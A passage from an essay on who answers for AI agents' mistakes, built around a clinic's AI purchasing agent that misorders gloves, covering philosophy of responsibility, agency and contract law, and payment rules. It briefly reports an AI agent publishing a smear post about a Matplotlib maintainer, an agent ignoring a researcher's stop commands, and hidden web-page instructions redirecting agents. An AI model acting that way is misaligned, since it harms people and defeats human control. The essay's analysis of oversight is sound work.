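*Pitfalls of Being in the World* (Mason, 2023) recounts Susan Wolf's slightly different version of the story, in which the driver had neglected his brakes. After killing the child, he tells himself that his fault was small, no worse than that of other careless drivers who hit nobody. Wolf criticizes him for regarding his real self as ending where his will ends, as if the child's death were no part of his life. She does not accuse him of denying any responsibility he already had.

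Mira's connection to the gloves is looser than the driver's to the child, but of the same kind, because she started the purchasing. The clinic's cleaner also has to step around the boxes but did not start it. But Mira's feelings about the gloves are poor evidence of what she owes. According to Mason, the philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that people can feel agent-regret when nobody should hold them responsible, and can fail to feel it when somebody should.

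### Actions at the edge of one's agency

David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011) distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People are responsible for their own actions, or perhaps their intentions, whether or not they admit it. Other things are too remote from a person for him to take responsibility for them. Someone alive today, for example, can't become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves by announcing that he takes responsibility for it.

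Enoch calls the area between these extremes penumbral agency, after the partial shadow around a full one. His examples are the actions of one's young children or one's country, and the consequences of one's own actions that one didn't control. People aren't responsible for these things, but they can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes they have a moral duty to do so. This explains why it seems that the lorry driver is innocent but would be wrong to walk away. Luck affects which duties he has, as it does for someone who happens to walk past a person in trouble, but it doesn't make him a worse driver.

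The ten orders seem to fall in the penumbra of Mira's agency, because they resulted from her instruction but were outside her control. They are also in the penumbra for the deployer's engineers, whose software counted the stock. Another customer, whose own AI agent bought the right gloves, is too remote from Mira's orders to take responsibility for them.

A duty to become answerable seems to differ from being answerable already, much as a duty to make a promise differs from a duty to keep one. Mira could therefore have a duty to take on responsibility for explaining the gloves without yet having a duty to explain them. If her partner has covered for her all summer, she may have a duty to promise him a week off. Until she does, he can complain that she hasn't offered, but he can't hold her to any particular week. In the same way, Mira could complain that the deployer ought to come forward,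 but not yet that it has broken a duty to explain. This difference matters little to someone who only wants to know what went wrong.

Mason thinks Enoch's account is about accepting liability, and she doubts that it describes responsibility. A person who accepts liability takes on duties of repair without accepting that the action was their own. If Mason is right, that may be enough for most people whose money an AI agent has wasted, but probably not for the relatives of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example.

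### Entanglement with a system one built

Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. Although the parents didn't pour the gravy, people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would have missed something about being parents.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) uses this example to introduce moral entanglement, a relation that arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. Dog owners and employees of polluting companies can be entangled in the same way. An entangled person is not to blame but has reason to do roughly what someone at fault would have to do.

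Goetze gives two reasons why people who develop AI systems are entangled with them. First, they choose the training data, write the formula that rewards the system during training, and decide when training is finished. Their purposes shape how the system responds, even when a particular response surprises the developers. Second, they are usually in the best position to anticipate harm and to correct the system afterwards. So when it causes harm, they should explain what happened, apologise, offer compensation where possible and change the system. Goetze suggests that developers of autonomous weapons should perhaps stop working on them.

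The same relation seems to entitle developers to some credit for the good their systems do, as parents may be proud of a child. This makes it hard to defend the common practice of celebrating an AI agent's discoveries as company achievements while treating its mistakes as someone else's responsibility.

In Goetze's account, entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to who someone is, which is why parents have to take on more responsibility than citizens do. But this gives odd results at work. If two engineers wrote the same faulty stock counter, the one whose job is central to who she is would owe Mira more than the one who works only for the pay.

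Mason offers a way to repair this by arguing that there are better and worse ways to understand one's roles. She imagines a man who has done everything he can for both his depressed child and his depressed brother, and feels no more responsible for the child's unhappiness than for the brother's. Mason thinks he is getting parenthood a bit wrong. The engineer who shrugs could likewise be getting her job wrong, even if it means little to her.

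Even then, hundreds of people may have worked on the software. Goetze's account gives many of them a reason to respond, but Mira still doesn't know which of them will ring her.

### Making oneself answerable by saying so

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems leave responsibility gaps, though he has since argued that many people are answerable for what AI does. He asks whether people can close these gaps by an act of will. A patient who consents to an operation makes it permissible just by communicating the intention to do so. Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power.

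His model is the philosopher David Owens's account of promising. If Mira promises to lend a friend her car, the friend gains control over one of her duties, since he can insist on it or release her. Owens thinks that people have an interest in having such control and in being able to give it to others, and that this is why promises bind. Kiener's parallel argument runs roughly like this:

1. People harmed by an AI system have an important interest in someone owing them an answer, and in being able to insist on it or waive it.
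2. When there is a responsibility gap, nobody owes them one yet.
3. People who helped to build or use the system have an interest in being able to owe it, because they can then help those who were harmed and act well towards them.
4. Only a power to make oneself answerable at will can serve these interests.
5. If a power to take on duties serves important interests on both sides that would otherwise go unserved, people have that power, as they do with promises.
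6. Therefore, people who helped to build or use an AI system can make themselves answerable for harm it caused.

Owing an answer can also bring further duties, such as apologising, checking on the people harmed and taking precautions.

The fifth premise may seem too strong, since wanting a power doesn't usually create one. Kiener himself says he isn't obliged to paint his neighbour's house just because the neighbour has an interest in his being obliged to. But a power to bind only oneself is presumably different, because it imposes nothing on anyone unwilling. Kiener also argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people involved in a harm make themselves answerable for it, which is plausible because it's hard to see who would have grounds to object.

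The fourth premise is weaker, because Mira could simply promise her partner that she will explain the orders, ring the supplier and set a monthly limit. Kiener's discussion of apologies suggests that this would leave out a real apology, which he holds must admit responsibility. Without responsibility, on his view, "I'm sorry" expresses only regret. But the comparison with promises works least well here. Mira can promise what she will do next, but she would be apologising for her part in last week's orders, which nothing she says today can change. It helps that Kiener limits the power to take responsibility to people who were involved, but then Mira's involvement seems to make the apology fitting more than her declaration does. His argument therefore gives good support to new duties to explain and follow up, but less to the apology.

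The declaration can still be useful to someone who rejects the second premise, as Kiener later does. Kiener suggests that it could transfer responsibility from a group in which each person's share is unclear to one person, who becomes primarily responsible. "Transfer" is a risky word, because the others might think they are no longer responsible. It would be safer to say that the person volunteers to be the first to answer for the action.

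### Accepting blame that nobody deserves

Champagne and Tonkens wanted a military commander to accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. They called this "blank check" responsibility. Kiener replied with a dilemma. If the commander did nothing wrong, declaring that she accepts blame can't make it fitting to blame her, just as people can't make themselves fitting objects of hatred by announcing that they are. If she did wrong, blame is fitting without any declaration.

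Kiener argues that criminal offences that need no proof of fault don't support the blank cheque, because they are normally minor offences with little stigma, and the burden usually falls on those who benefit most from a dangerous activity. Killing surrendering soldiers is a grave crime, and the commander isn't the main beneficiary of the weapons. Letting commanders refuse responsibility would make the arrangement fairer to them, but the more freely they could refuse, the more often nobody would accept it.

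So Mira can pay the bill and answer the questions, but volunteering to take the blame doesn't make her blameworthy. It can also cause harm. If she tells her partner the whole thing was her fault, he may never ask the deployer about the stock counter, and the next clinic will get useless gloves too.

When someone accepts responsibility for an action they did not choose, others also have to respond properly. Jake Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that people should learn to respond without blame to someone who has caused harm through no fault of their own, and suggests that compensation law and restorative justice could help show how.

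### Whether anyone can hold the speaker to it

A company that says "We take full responsibility" commits itself to very little if nobody is then entitled to ask it anything. Kiener's first premise explains why such statements annoy people. People who have been harmed want some control over what happens next, which an announcement doesn't give them.

In March 2026 Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care doctor and bioethicist, described a case of this kind in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent researched him and published a blog post that portrayed a routine review as prejudice. The person behind the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

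Shambaugh got an explanation of sorts, but he couldn't hold anyone to an apology or a correction as long as its author stayed anonymous. A reasonable test of any acceptance of responsibility is whether the person harmed can now demand something they couldn't before. Mira's offer to her partner passes if she has to show him her instruction to the AI agent when he asks.

### The junior employee

Suppose Mira had told the clinic's receptionist to keep an eye on the AI agent. When the boxes arrive, Mira says, "You were watching it, so this one's on you, isn't it?" The receptionist, who needs the job, says yes.

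A promise made under threat doesn't normally bind, and the same should hold for taking responsibility under threat. Kiener's argument depends partly on the speaker's own interest in being able to take responsibility, and that interest isn't served if she would lose her job for refusing.

Pressure can also work without any threat. Mason describes how social expectations lead people to take too much responsibility or too little. Women often feel guilty for failing to meet impossible demands at home, while men are under pressure to claim control. Mason uses the term "fake agency" to describe how people with little power sometimes insist that they were in charge because admitting they weren't is harder to bear. The receptionist may therefore sincerely believe that she should have caught the orders, but this doesn't show that she should have to answer for them.

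One part of Kiener's proposal could make this worse. He holds that taking responsibility is more valuable when the person was closer to the outcome in time or space, and when their contribution mattered more. Closeness points to whoever was at the screen, often the person in the moral crumple zone. The importance of the contribution can point back to the engineers. In the receptionist's case, importance should count for much more than closeness, because she can't explain or change the stock counter.

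### Before the event or after it

A company can name an owner for an AI agent before the agent starts work, or wait to see whether anyone accepts responsibility after something goes wrong. Someone who accepts it afterwards knows what they are accepting, because they can see the boxes, the bill and the upset supplier. Their offer may deserve some admiration, since they could have kept quiet. But the people harmed can't count on anyone making that offer, and people are probably less willing to make it for a massacre than for a €4,800 order.

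Naming an owner in advance gives outsiders someone to contact from the first day. It also gives the owner a reason to check on the AI agent, since they will have to answer questions about it. But the owner also accepts responsibility for harms they can't yet foresee. Kiener thinks this is unacceptable when it exposes them to blame or punishment, but he would allow employers to make answerability a condition of certain jobs. An owner who only has to explain what happened and follow up risks much less than one who could go to prison.

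An employer could still name the receptionist as the AI agent's owner just to have someone to blame. To prevent this, a named owner should have access to the agent's records and the power to stop it. The two kinds of acceptance also work well together. Mira could agree in advance to answer questions about anything the AI agent buys, and decide after each mistake whether she owes anyone more than an explanation.

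### Whether the AI agent could say it

Mira's AI agent could easily write "I did this, and I'm sorry." The first half might be true as a report of what caused the orders, and the supplier's receipts could confirm it. It is much more doubtful whether the sentence could also commit the agent to anything.

One argument that an AI system could be responsible for its actions is based on how responsibility works in practice. According to Goetze, Thomas Hellström argued in 2013 that people are already inclined to treat sufficiently autonomous military robots as responsible. Hellström added that a system trained by rewards and penalties might respond to something like praise and blame. If blame is meant to improve later behaviour, and a penalty improves the system's behaviour, the system seems to be responsible in a functional sense.

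Goetze replies that retraining a system is like retraining a dangerous dog. The trainer manages the dog but doesn't address it as someone who should have known better. The comparison between retraining and blame is also inexact for today's AI agents, because scolding one may change its next few steps but doesn't usually retrain the model.

Goetze also argued in 2022 that systems built to follow moral rules have no moral understanding because they can't reflect critically on those rules. Current language models can discuss the case against their own actions at length, so this objection needs more argument than it did then. But a well-written apology may show only that the model has learned what apologies look like.

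Legal personhood is another option, and it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. A company has no feelings, but it is a legal person because it can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. If an AI agent had its own funds and insurance, the glove supplier could claim against it without first working out whether Mira, the deployer or the developer was at fault. Others argue for personhood because people may owe moral consideration to AI systems that behave in certain ways. That is a separate question from responsibility, since a baby has rights but isn't held responsible for its actions.

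In Undark's article, Schiavi accepts that personhood is a tool for assigning rights and duties, but he opposes using it for AI agents. He compares an AI agent with a doctor who makes a justified decision but still feels responsible because no option met every obligation, a feeling clinical ethicists call moral residue. An AI agent can produce words of regret, but in his view it can't bear a penalty, repair the damage or ask for forgiveness.

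The objection about penalties is strong. If a court ordered Mira's AI agent to shut down, the deployer could start an identical copy the same afternoon. The objection about repair is weaker, because an AI agent can open a cryptocurrency wallet and pay from it. But somebody has to fund the wallet, and an owner who left €500 in it would limit the supplier's claim to €500. The law could require insurance to cover the rest, but it could require the owner to buy that insurance without making the AI agent a person.

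Schiavi's main worry is "responsibility laundering", in which people use an AI agent's status as a legal person to say that they weren't the ones who acted. One airline has already argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Companies can shield their owners too, but a company has directors whom a court can question. An AI agent would need humans to fill that role, and they could answer for the agent just as well if it weren't a legal person.

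### A chain back to a human

Instead of personhood, Schiavi proposes what he calls authorized agency. It has four parts:

1. An authority envelope sets out what the AI agent may do, to whom, with what data and under what conditions. "The agent can use email" is too broad. The envelope should specify the kinds of message, the recipients and the purposes, and say when the agent must stop or ask its owner.
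2. A human-of-record, who is a publicly named person, authorises the envelope and remains answerable for the AI agent even if it becomes able to act outside it. Naming "the team" isn't enough.
3. Interrupt authority is that person's right to pause or disable the AI agent without having to bargain with it and without a penalty from their institution.
4. An answerability chain leads from each action back to the person who authorised the agent, so that others can find out who set its scope, who could have prevented the action and who must answer for it.

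Mira's envelope might let the AI agent buy the usual gloves from two suppliers, for up to €1,000 a month, and require it to stop if a delivery doesn't match the order. If the agent bought something else, the order would fall outside her authorisation, and Hobbes would not have called it hers. She would still have to answer for it because she had agreed to. This is reasonable as long as answering for the order means explaining it and putting things right, but if it meant accepting blame, her agreement would again be a blank cheque.

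Interrupt authority, the right to stop the AI agent, is the most useful part for the junior employee. A receptionist who would get into trouble for switching off the agent doesn't have it, so the clinic couldn't properly name her as the human-of-record. But this right does little good if the agent doesn't respond, as the Meta researcher found when the AI agent deleting her email ignored her commands.

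A publicly named person also gives up some privacy and may attract abuse from strangers, which could discourage careful people from taking the role. The proposal relies on owners coming forward. The person behind the Matplotlib attack chose to stay anonymous, and Schiavi doesn't explain who would have made them give their name. The platform that ran the AI agent or the site that hosted its blog could have required a name before letting the agent publish.

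## When the law treats an agent's action as a person's own

The glove supplier has delivered 40 boxes and wants €4,800. It needs to know whether the orders bind the clinic, which is a separate question from whether Mira is to blame or has offered to sort things out. Under contract law, the answer usually depends on what the supplier could see rather than what Mira had in mind.

### If a human had placed the orders

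Suppose the clinic employs a purchasing manager, Jonas. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under the Restatement, an order he places can bind the clinic through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

Jonas has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what Mira has said or done towards him, that she wants him to place the order. She can give this authority in words or by implication. A law firm's guide on Mondaq suggests that courts might treat a user's commands and settings as evidence of an AI agent's express authority, and might find implied authority where the user has repeatedly let the agent do a kind of task without stepping in. The second suggestion needs caution because many users stop checking what their AI agents do, and a failure to check is poor evidence that the user wants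 the agent to do the task.

Apparent authority depends on the supplier's beliefs. If Mira introduced Jonas as the clinic's buyer, or paid for his earlier orders, the supplier can reasonably believe that he may buy gloves. His order then binds the clinic even if Mira had privately told him never to spend more than €500. But the supplier's belief has to come from something Mira did, so Jonas can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

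If Mira ratifies an unauthorised order, the law treats it as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify by telling the supplier that she accepts the order, or by using the gloves. The Restatement sets limits on this:

- Ratification doesn't bind her if she lacked important facts and didn't realise it.
- She can't accept the good half of a single transaction and reject the rest.
- She can't ratify once the supplier has withdrawn, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair.

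Storing the boxes while she argues with the supplier shouldn't count as acceptance, although a month of silence might begin to look like it.

If Jonas had no authority of either kind and Mira doesn't ratify the order, it doesn't bind the clinic. The supplier can then usually claim against Jonas, because someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so. If an AI agent had placed the order instead, there would be no person in Jonas's position for the supplier to claim against.

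### Software as an instrument

The Restatement's commentary rules out treating a computer program as a principal or an agent. It describes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, at least "at present". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other equipment had malfunctioned. On this view, the law would treat an order from Mira's AI agent like an order from her fax machine.

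Treating the AI agent as the clinic's equipment can be harsher on Mira than agency law would be. Suppose she asks for a price comparison, and the AI agent instead buys gloves from a seller who has never dealt with the clinic. If Jonas had done that, he would have had no actual authority and probably no apparent authority, so there would be no contract. But if the AI agent counts as equipment, the order is the clinic's, and Mira has to rely on the rules about mistakes to escape it.

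The AI agent also differs from a fax machine because it chooses the gloves. A court that wanted to keep closer to agency law could ask what a sensible employee would have believed Mira wanted, which is the test suggested earlier for the scope of an approval. But actual authority depends on the agent's own reasonable belief, so the court would have to substitute the belief of an imagined employee.

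A company can be an agent because, unlike a program, it can agree to act for someone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which sells AI software for screening applicants, was an agent of the employers who used the software. The defendant and alleged agent was the company, although Mondaq's guide describes the court as reasoning that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent.

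### The airline and its chatbot

The instrument view also covers information that people get from software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow the reduction for completed travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back and then applied, but the airline refused.

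Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

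People sometimes cite the case for more than it decided. It doesn't bind courts, and it rested on negligent misrepresentation: the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for Air Canada. Still, the airline's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the advice, because companies regularly have to answer for what their staff tell customers. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, without which he might have had trouble proving what the chatbot had told him.

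### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

Courts in different countries could reach different conclusions about the same order. Kern's *From Code to Consent* points out that businesses can use AI in cross-border trade only if its contractual declarations are legally valid, and that separate national solutions create obstacles. In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that deals with international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can enact as it is or adapt.

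The Model Law applies to computer systems that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening. Article 5 prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it. Article 7 then determines whose action it was:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure decides.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
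3. An unexpected outcome is not enough, by itself, to defeat attribution.
4. Other law decides what follows from attribution, including who has to compensate whom.

The second rule depends on who "uses" the system. According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the Model Law, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is usual in the trade or between these parties. The person need not know about the individual steps the system took.

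For the gloves, most of this points to the clinic, which started the purchasing, set the limit and was supposed to benefit. The company that runs the AI agent has a real link to the order because it controlled how the software counted stock, but it had no use for the gloves. The guide adds that a company offering a system as a service isn't the user merely because it operates the system. If Mira's receptionist had set the AI agent to work, Article 7 might attribute the order to the receptionist, and agency law would then attribute it to the clinic.

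The guide shares the Restatement's view of software. It describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, and explains that Article 5 avoids the word "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise. Attribution in this sense links the output to a person, not to the system. It doesn't show that the person meant the output or should pay for every consequence. It also doesn't affect any claim Mira may have against the company that supplied her AI agent.

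### Orders the other side should have doubted

Article 8 is optional, because UNCITRAL's members worried that a special rule on unexpected actions could interfere with national contract law. It starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what comes out of it. The other party loses the right to rely on an action only if both of these conditions hold:

- The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
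- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

UNCITRAL's guide applies this whether a system works as designed, has a programming error or is interfered with by outsiders, so it covers hidden instructions on a web page. If the glove seller had planted text telling AI agents to reorder every day, the seller would know that Mira didn't expect the orders and could not hold her to them. If a stranger had planted the text, an innocent seller could probably still hold her to the orders.

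The first condition raises the same problem as the dispute over foresight and moral responsibility. People generally know that AI agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, so if expecting that kind of mistake is enough to fail the condition, Article 8 will rarely help anyone. Under the guide, courts should consider the particular action at the time it happened, which favours a narrower reading. They may also consider what the user had been told about the system. A deployer's warning that its AI agent sometimes misreads stock lists could therefore weaken Mira's position against the supplier, although, according to the guide, users may not understand such information.

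No state appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview, dated 13 April 2026, records which countries have adopted eleven of its model laws, but it has no column for the one on automated contracting. UNCITRAL relies partly on states to report their legislation, so it may have missed an enactment. Model laws can be widely adopted over time. UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

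Mauritius has updated its law but left attribution open. The Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* upholds contracts that automated systems make without human review, whether they deal with a person or with each other. It has no counterpart to Article 7, so a Mauritian court could find the glove contract valid under the act but would have to look elsewhere to decide whose contract it was. The president signed the act in May 2026, and it takes effect on dates the government must proclaim.

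### The American rules

The United States has had rules on automated contracts for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a model text that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, but the official comments treat such a program as a tool of the person using it.

Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this "in any manner", for instance by showing that a password system works reliably. According to the comments, a person's acts include what their electronic agent does. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. So the glove supplier doesn't need a record of Mira's approval. The clinic's account, its delivery address and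 the evidence that its software placed the orders may be enough to attribute the orders to the clinic.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts that electronic agents help to form, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, which leaves that question to other law.

Section 10 of UETA deals with errors. Suppose someone types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to correct it. She can avoid the order if she promptly tells the shop, returns or disposes of the goods as the shop reasonably asks, and hasn't benefited from them. A shop can't remove this protection in its terms. However, the rule only protects individuals who make an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. In version 2, Mira made no typing error, and her own software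 chose the gloves. The new Mauritian act has a similar rule with the same limitation.

Section 10 leaves other errors to the ordinary law of mistake. In American contract law, a side that makes a mistake can generally get out of the contract only if the other side knew or should have known of the mistake, caused it, or would be enforcing a grossly unfair bargain. The mistaken side must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake. In practice this is close to Article 8, because the outcome under both depends heavily on what the supplier knew.

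### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The supplier may know nothing if a program accepts its orders. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with a program written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had set the program to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoins each if it lacked enough market data to calculate a normal price. The market price at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

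In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, stopped its own software from placing orders, leaving little to trade against. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of some customers who had borrowed to trade, and its software bought ether for them from the only sellers left. One of these, B2C2, sold its ether for more than 3,000 bitcoins, at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

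The programs had no knowledge, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to consider. The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. They found that he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if market data failed. B2C2 won the contract claim by four judges to one.

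The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this gave too much weight to what the programmer had thought in advance. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would conclude on learning what had happened, and he believed such a trader would see at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Whoever wrote the glove supplier's ordering website presumably never thought about Mira's clinic, so on the majority's approach the supplier would almost never count as knowing of a mistake. On Mance's approach, a court would ask what a sensible sales clerk would have thought on seeing the tenth order. Mance's approach seems fairer for AI agents, since otherwise a company could protect itself by making sure that no human looked at its orders. But sellers would be less certain which sales were final.

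The majority relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Nobody wrote a rule telling Mira's AI agent to buy these gloves, so no programmer's thinking explains the order. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop further for AI. UNCITRAL's members later considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances in which that person put it into operation. They dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

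### Mira's three orders

In version 1, where Mira saw and approved the full order, the order binds the clinic under all these rules. The recorded approval makes the supplier's case easier to prove. It also prevents Mira from arguing that she could not have expected the order, because she had it on her screen. Her private limit of €500 doesn't help either, because the supplier never knew about it.

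The lack of approval in version 2 doesn't by itself release the clinic. The first order of four boxes almost certainly binds it, because the order wouldn't have seemed odd to the supplier. Whether the later ones do depends on the facts. If the supplier's staff knew that the clinic normally bought one box a month, and then saw ten orders for an unfamiliar glove within a week, Article 8 or the law of mistake might free Mira from most of them. But if the orders arrived over several months and the boxes piled up in plain view, she could reasonably have expected more, and the supplier had no reason to worry.

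In version 3, Mira answered only the question "Reorder gloves?", but the supplier received an ordinary order for 40 boxes from the clinic's account. The order probably binds the clinic, even if the record clearly shows that she never saw the details. That record would help her in a complaint against the deployer.

An approval has more effect on the supplier when the supplier can see it. Signed payment mandates could carry Mira's approval along with the order. A supplier that received her approval for a reorder with an order for gloves the clinic had never bought could hardly claim to have suspected nothing. The clinic and the supplier could also agree that purchases above €1,000 a month need Mira's signature. Under Article 7's first rule, the third order in version 2 would then not count as the clinic's, because it would have brought the month's total to €1,440 without her signature.

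### Writing the rules into a contract

Businesses can make such agreements without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms that companies can copy into contracts with each other or with an online marketplace. The European Law Institute (ELI), a research body, is developing the terms with UNCITRAL and had not approved the May 2026 draft.

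By default, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can make an exception for unexpected outcomes, but they first have to define which outcomes count as unexpected. The draft offers three definitions, which would lead to different results for Mira's ten orders.

| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Effect on version 2 |
|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | If the contract allows orders of medical supplies up to €500, none of the ten is unexpected. |
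| is not one the parties could reasonably expect, given the system and its purposes | The first order may be expected, but the later ones are more doubtful. |
| departs from the parameters or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | The orders are probably unexpected, because Mira's objective was to stock gloves that the clinic could use. |

The last definition suits Mira best, but it makes the supplier bear the risk of instructions it has never seen. The first is easier to apply, but it leaves her with every foolish purchase that fits the wording. The drafters don't recommend one over the others.

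The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. One option frees the user from the order. Another lets the user object and start a joint review, which seems weak because the supplier can refuse to cancel the order. Two others require the user to tell the supplier promptly that it doesn't want to be bound, and one of these states that a user who fails to do so loses the exception. This last option seems the fairest for goods like gloves, because the supplier learns quickly whether it has made a sale and the user can't wait to see whether the price rises before deciding to keep them.

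Under the draft, companies can also list the systems that each side may use. A party that uses an unlisted AI agent might then breach the contract or lose the right to rely on the exception for unexpected outcomes.

When companies have not dealt with each other before, someone has to make the terms available to the software at the moment of sale. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) announced an open standard for this, with Google and IBM among the contributors. The standard is meant to let AI agents find and verify a deal's terms, its governing law and how disputes will be resolved. The association's business is resolving commercial disputes, so it has an interest in the standard's success.

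### Whether the payment was authorised

Someone who can't cancel a purchase may try to get the money back from their bank. Banks usually have to refund unauthorised payments, but payment law defines an unauthorised payment separately from an unauthorised purchase.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card or login, the payment counts as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments. Under the Truth in Lending Act, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person also had no implied or apparent authority. The Act limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50.

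These definitions are hard to apply to an AI agent because they refer to "a person". If the AI agent is the customer's tool, the customer made the payment, so it wasn't unauthorised. If a court treats the AI agent like a person who received the login, the payment often still doesn't count as unauthorised, because the customer handed the login over. Operator had no actual authority to buy the journalist's eggs, but he had given it his logins, and a card company could also argue that he benefited from the purchase.

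Fraud makes it harder to decide whether a customer authorised a payment. Consumers keep their protection against unauthorised payments if a thief tricks them into revealing a login and then uses it. A thief who hides instructions on a web page never gets the login, but misleads the AI agent that has it. This could count as theft, or as tricking the customer into sending money, which American law generally treats as an authorised payment.

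European law puts more weight on consent. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The payer can consent to a single payment or a series. If the payer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that its systems authenticated and recorded it correctly, and a record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised it. Businesses can agree to weaker protection, so Mira would have to check the clinic's contract with its bank.

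In version 1, the payment was authorised if Mira approved it through her bank's app. In version 2, much depends on what she agreed to when she connected the AI agent to the account. If she consented to a series of payments of up to €500, each payment of €480 was probably authorised, even though nobody wanted the gloves. If she only gave the AI agent her password, she may not have consented in the agreed form. But the bank could argue that sharing the password was grossly negligent, and if it was, she might have to bear the whole loss.

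A card company can also promise more than the law requires, as American Express has done for AI agents' errors.

### Whether attribution is fair to consumers

A business that automates its purchasing can test the software and negotiate with its suppliers. A consumer who uses a shopping assistant can do neither, and has little control over how it works. The company that deploys the assistant can correct the software and spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers. Treating the assistant's mistakes as the consumer's own therefore seems unfair.

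But the seller is usually just as innocent and knows even less about the assistant. If customers could cancel whenever their software misjudged what they wanted, sellers would have good reason to block AI agents or raise prices for everyone. Attributing the order to the customer also doesn't settle who finally bears the loss, because the customer may have a claim against the deployer. In practice, though, few people will sue a large company over €60, and the company may try to exclude such claims in its terms.

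EU consumer law would let people undo many unwanted purchases made by AI agents, because online buyers can usually withdraw from a contract within 14 days without giving a reason. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, hotel bookings for particular dates or most passenger transport, so it wouldn't help with some of the most expensive mistakes, such as an agent buying a plane ticket to Japan for someone who wanted cheesecake ingredients.

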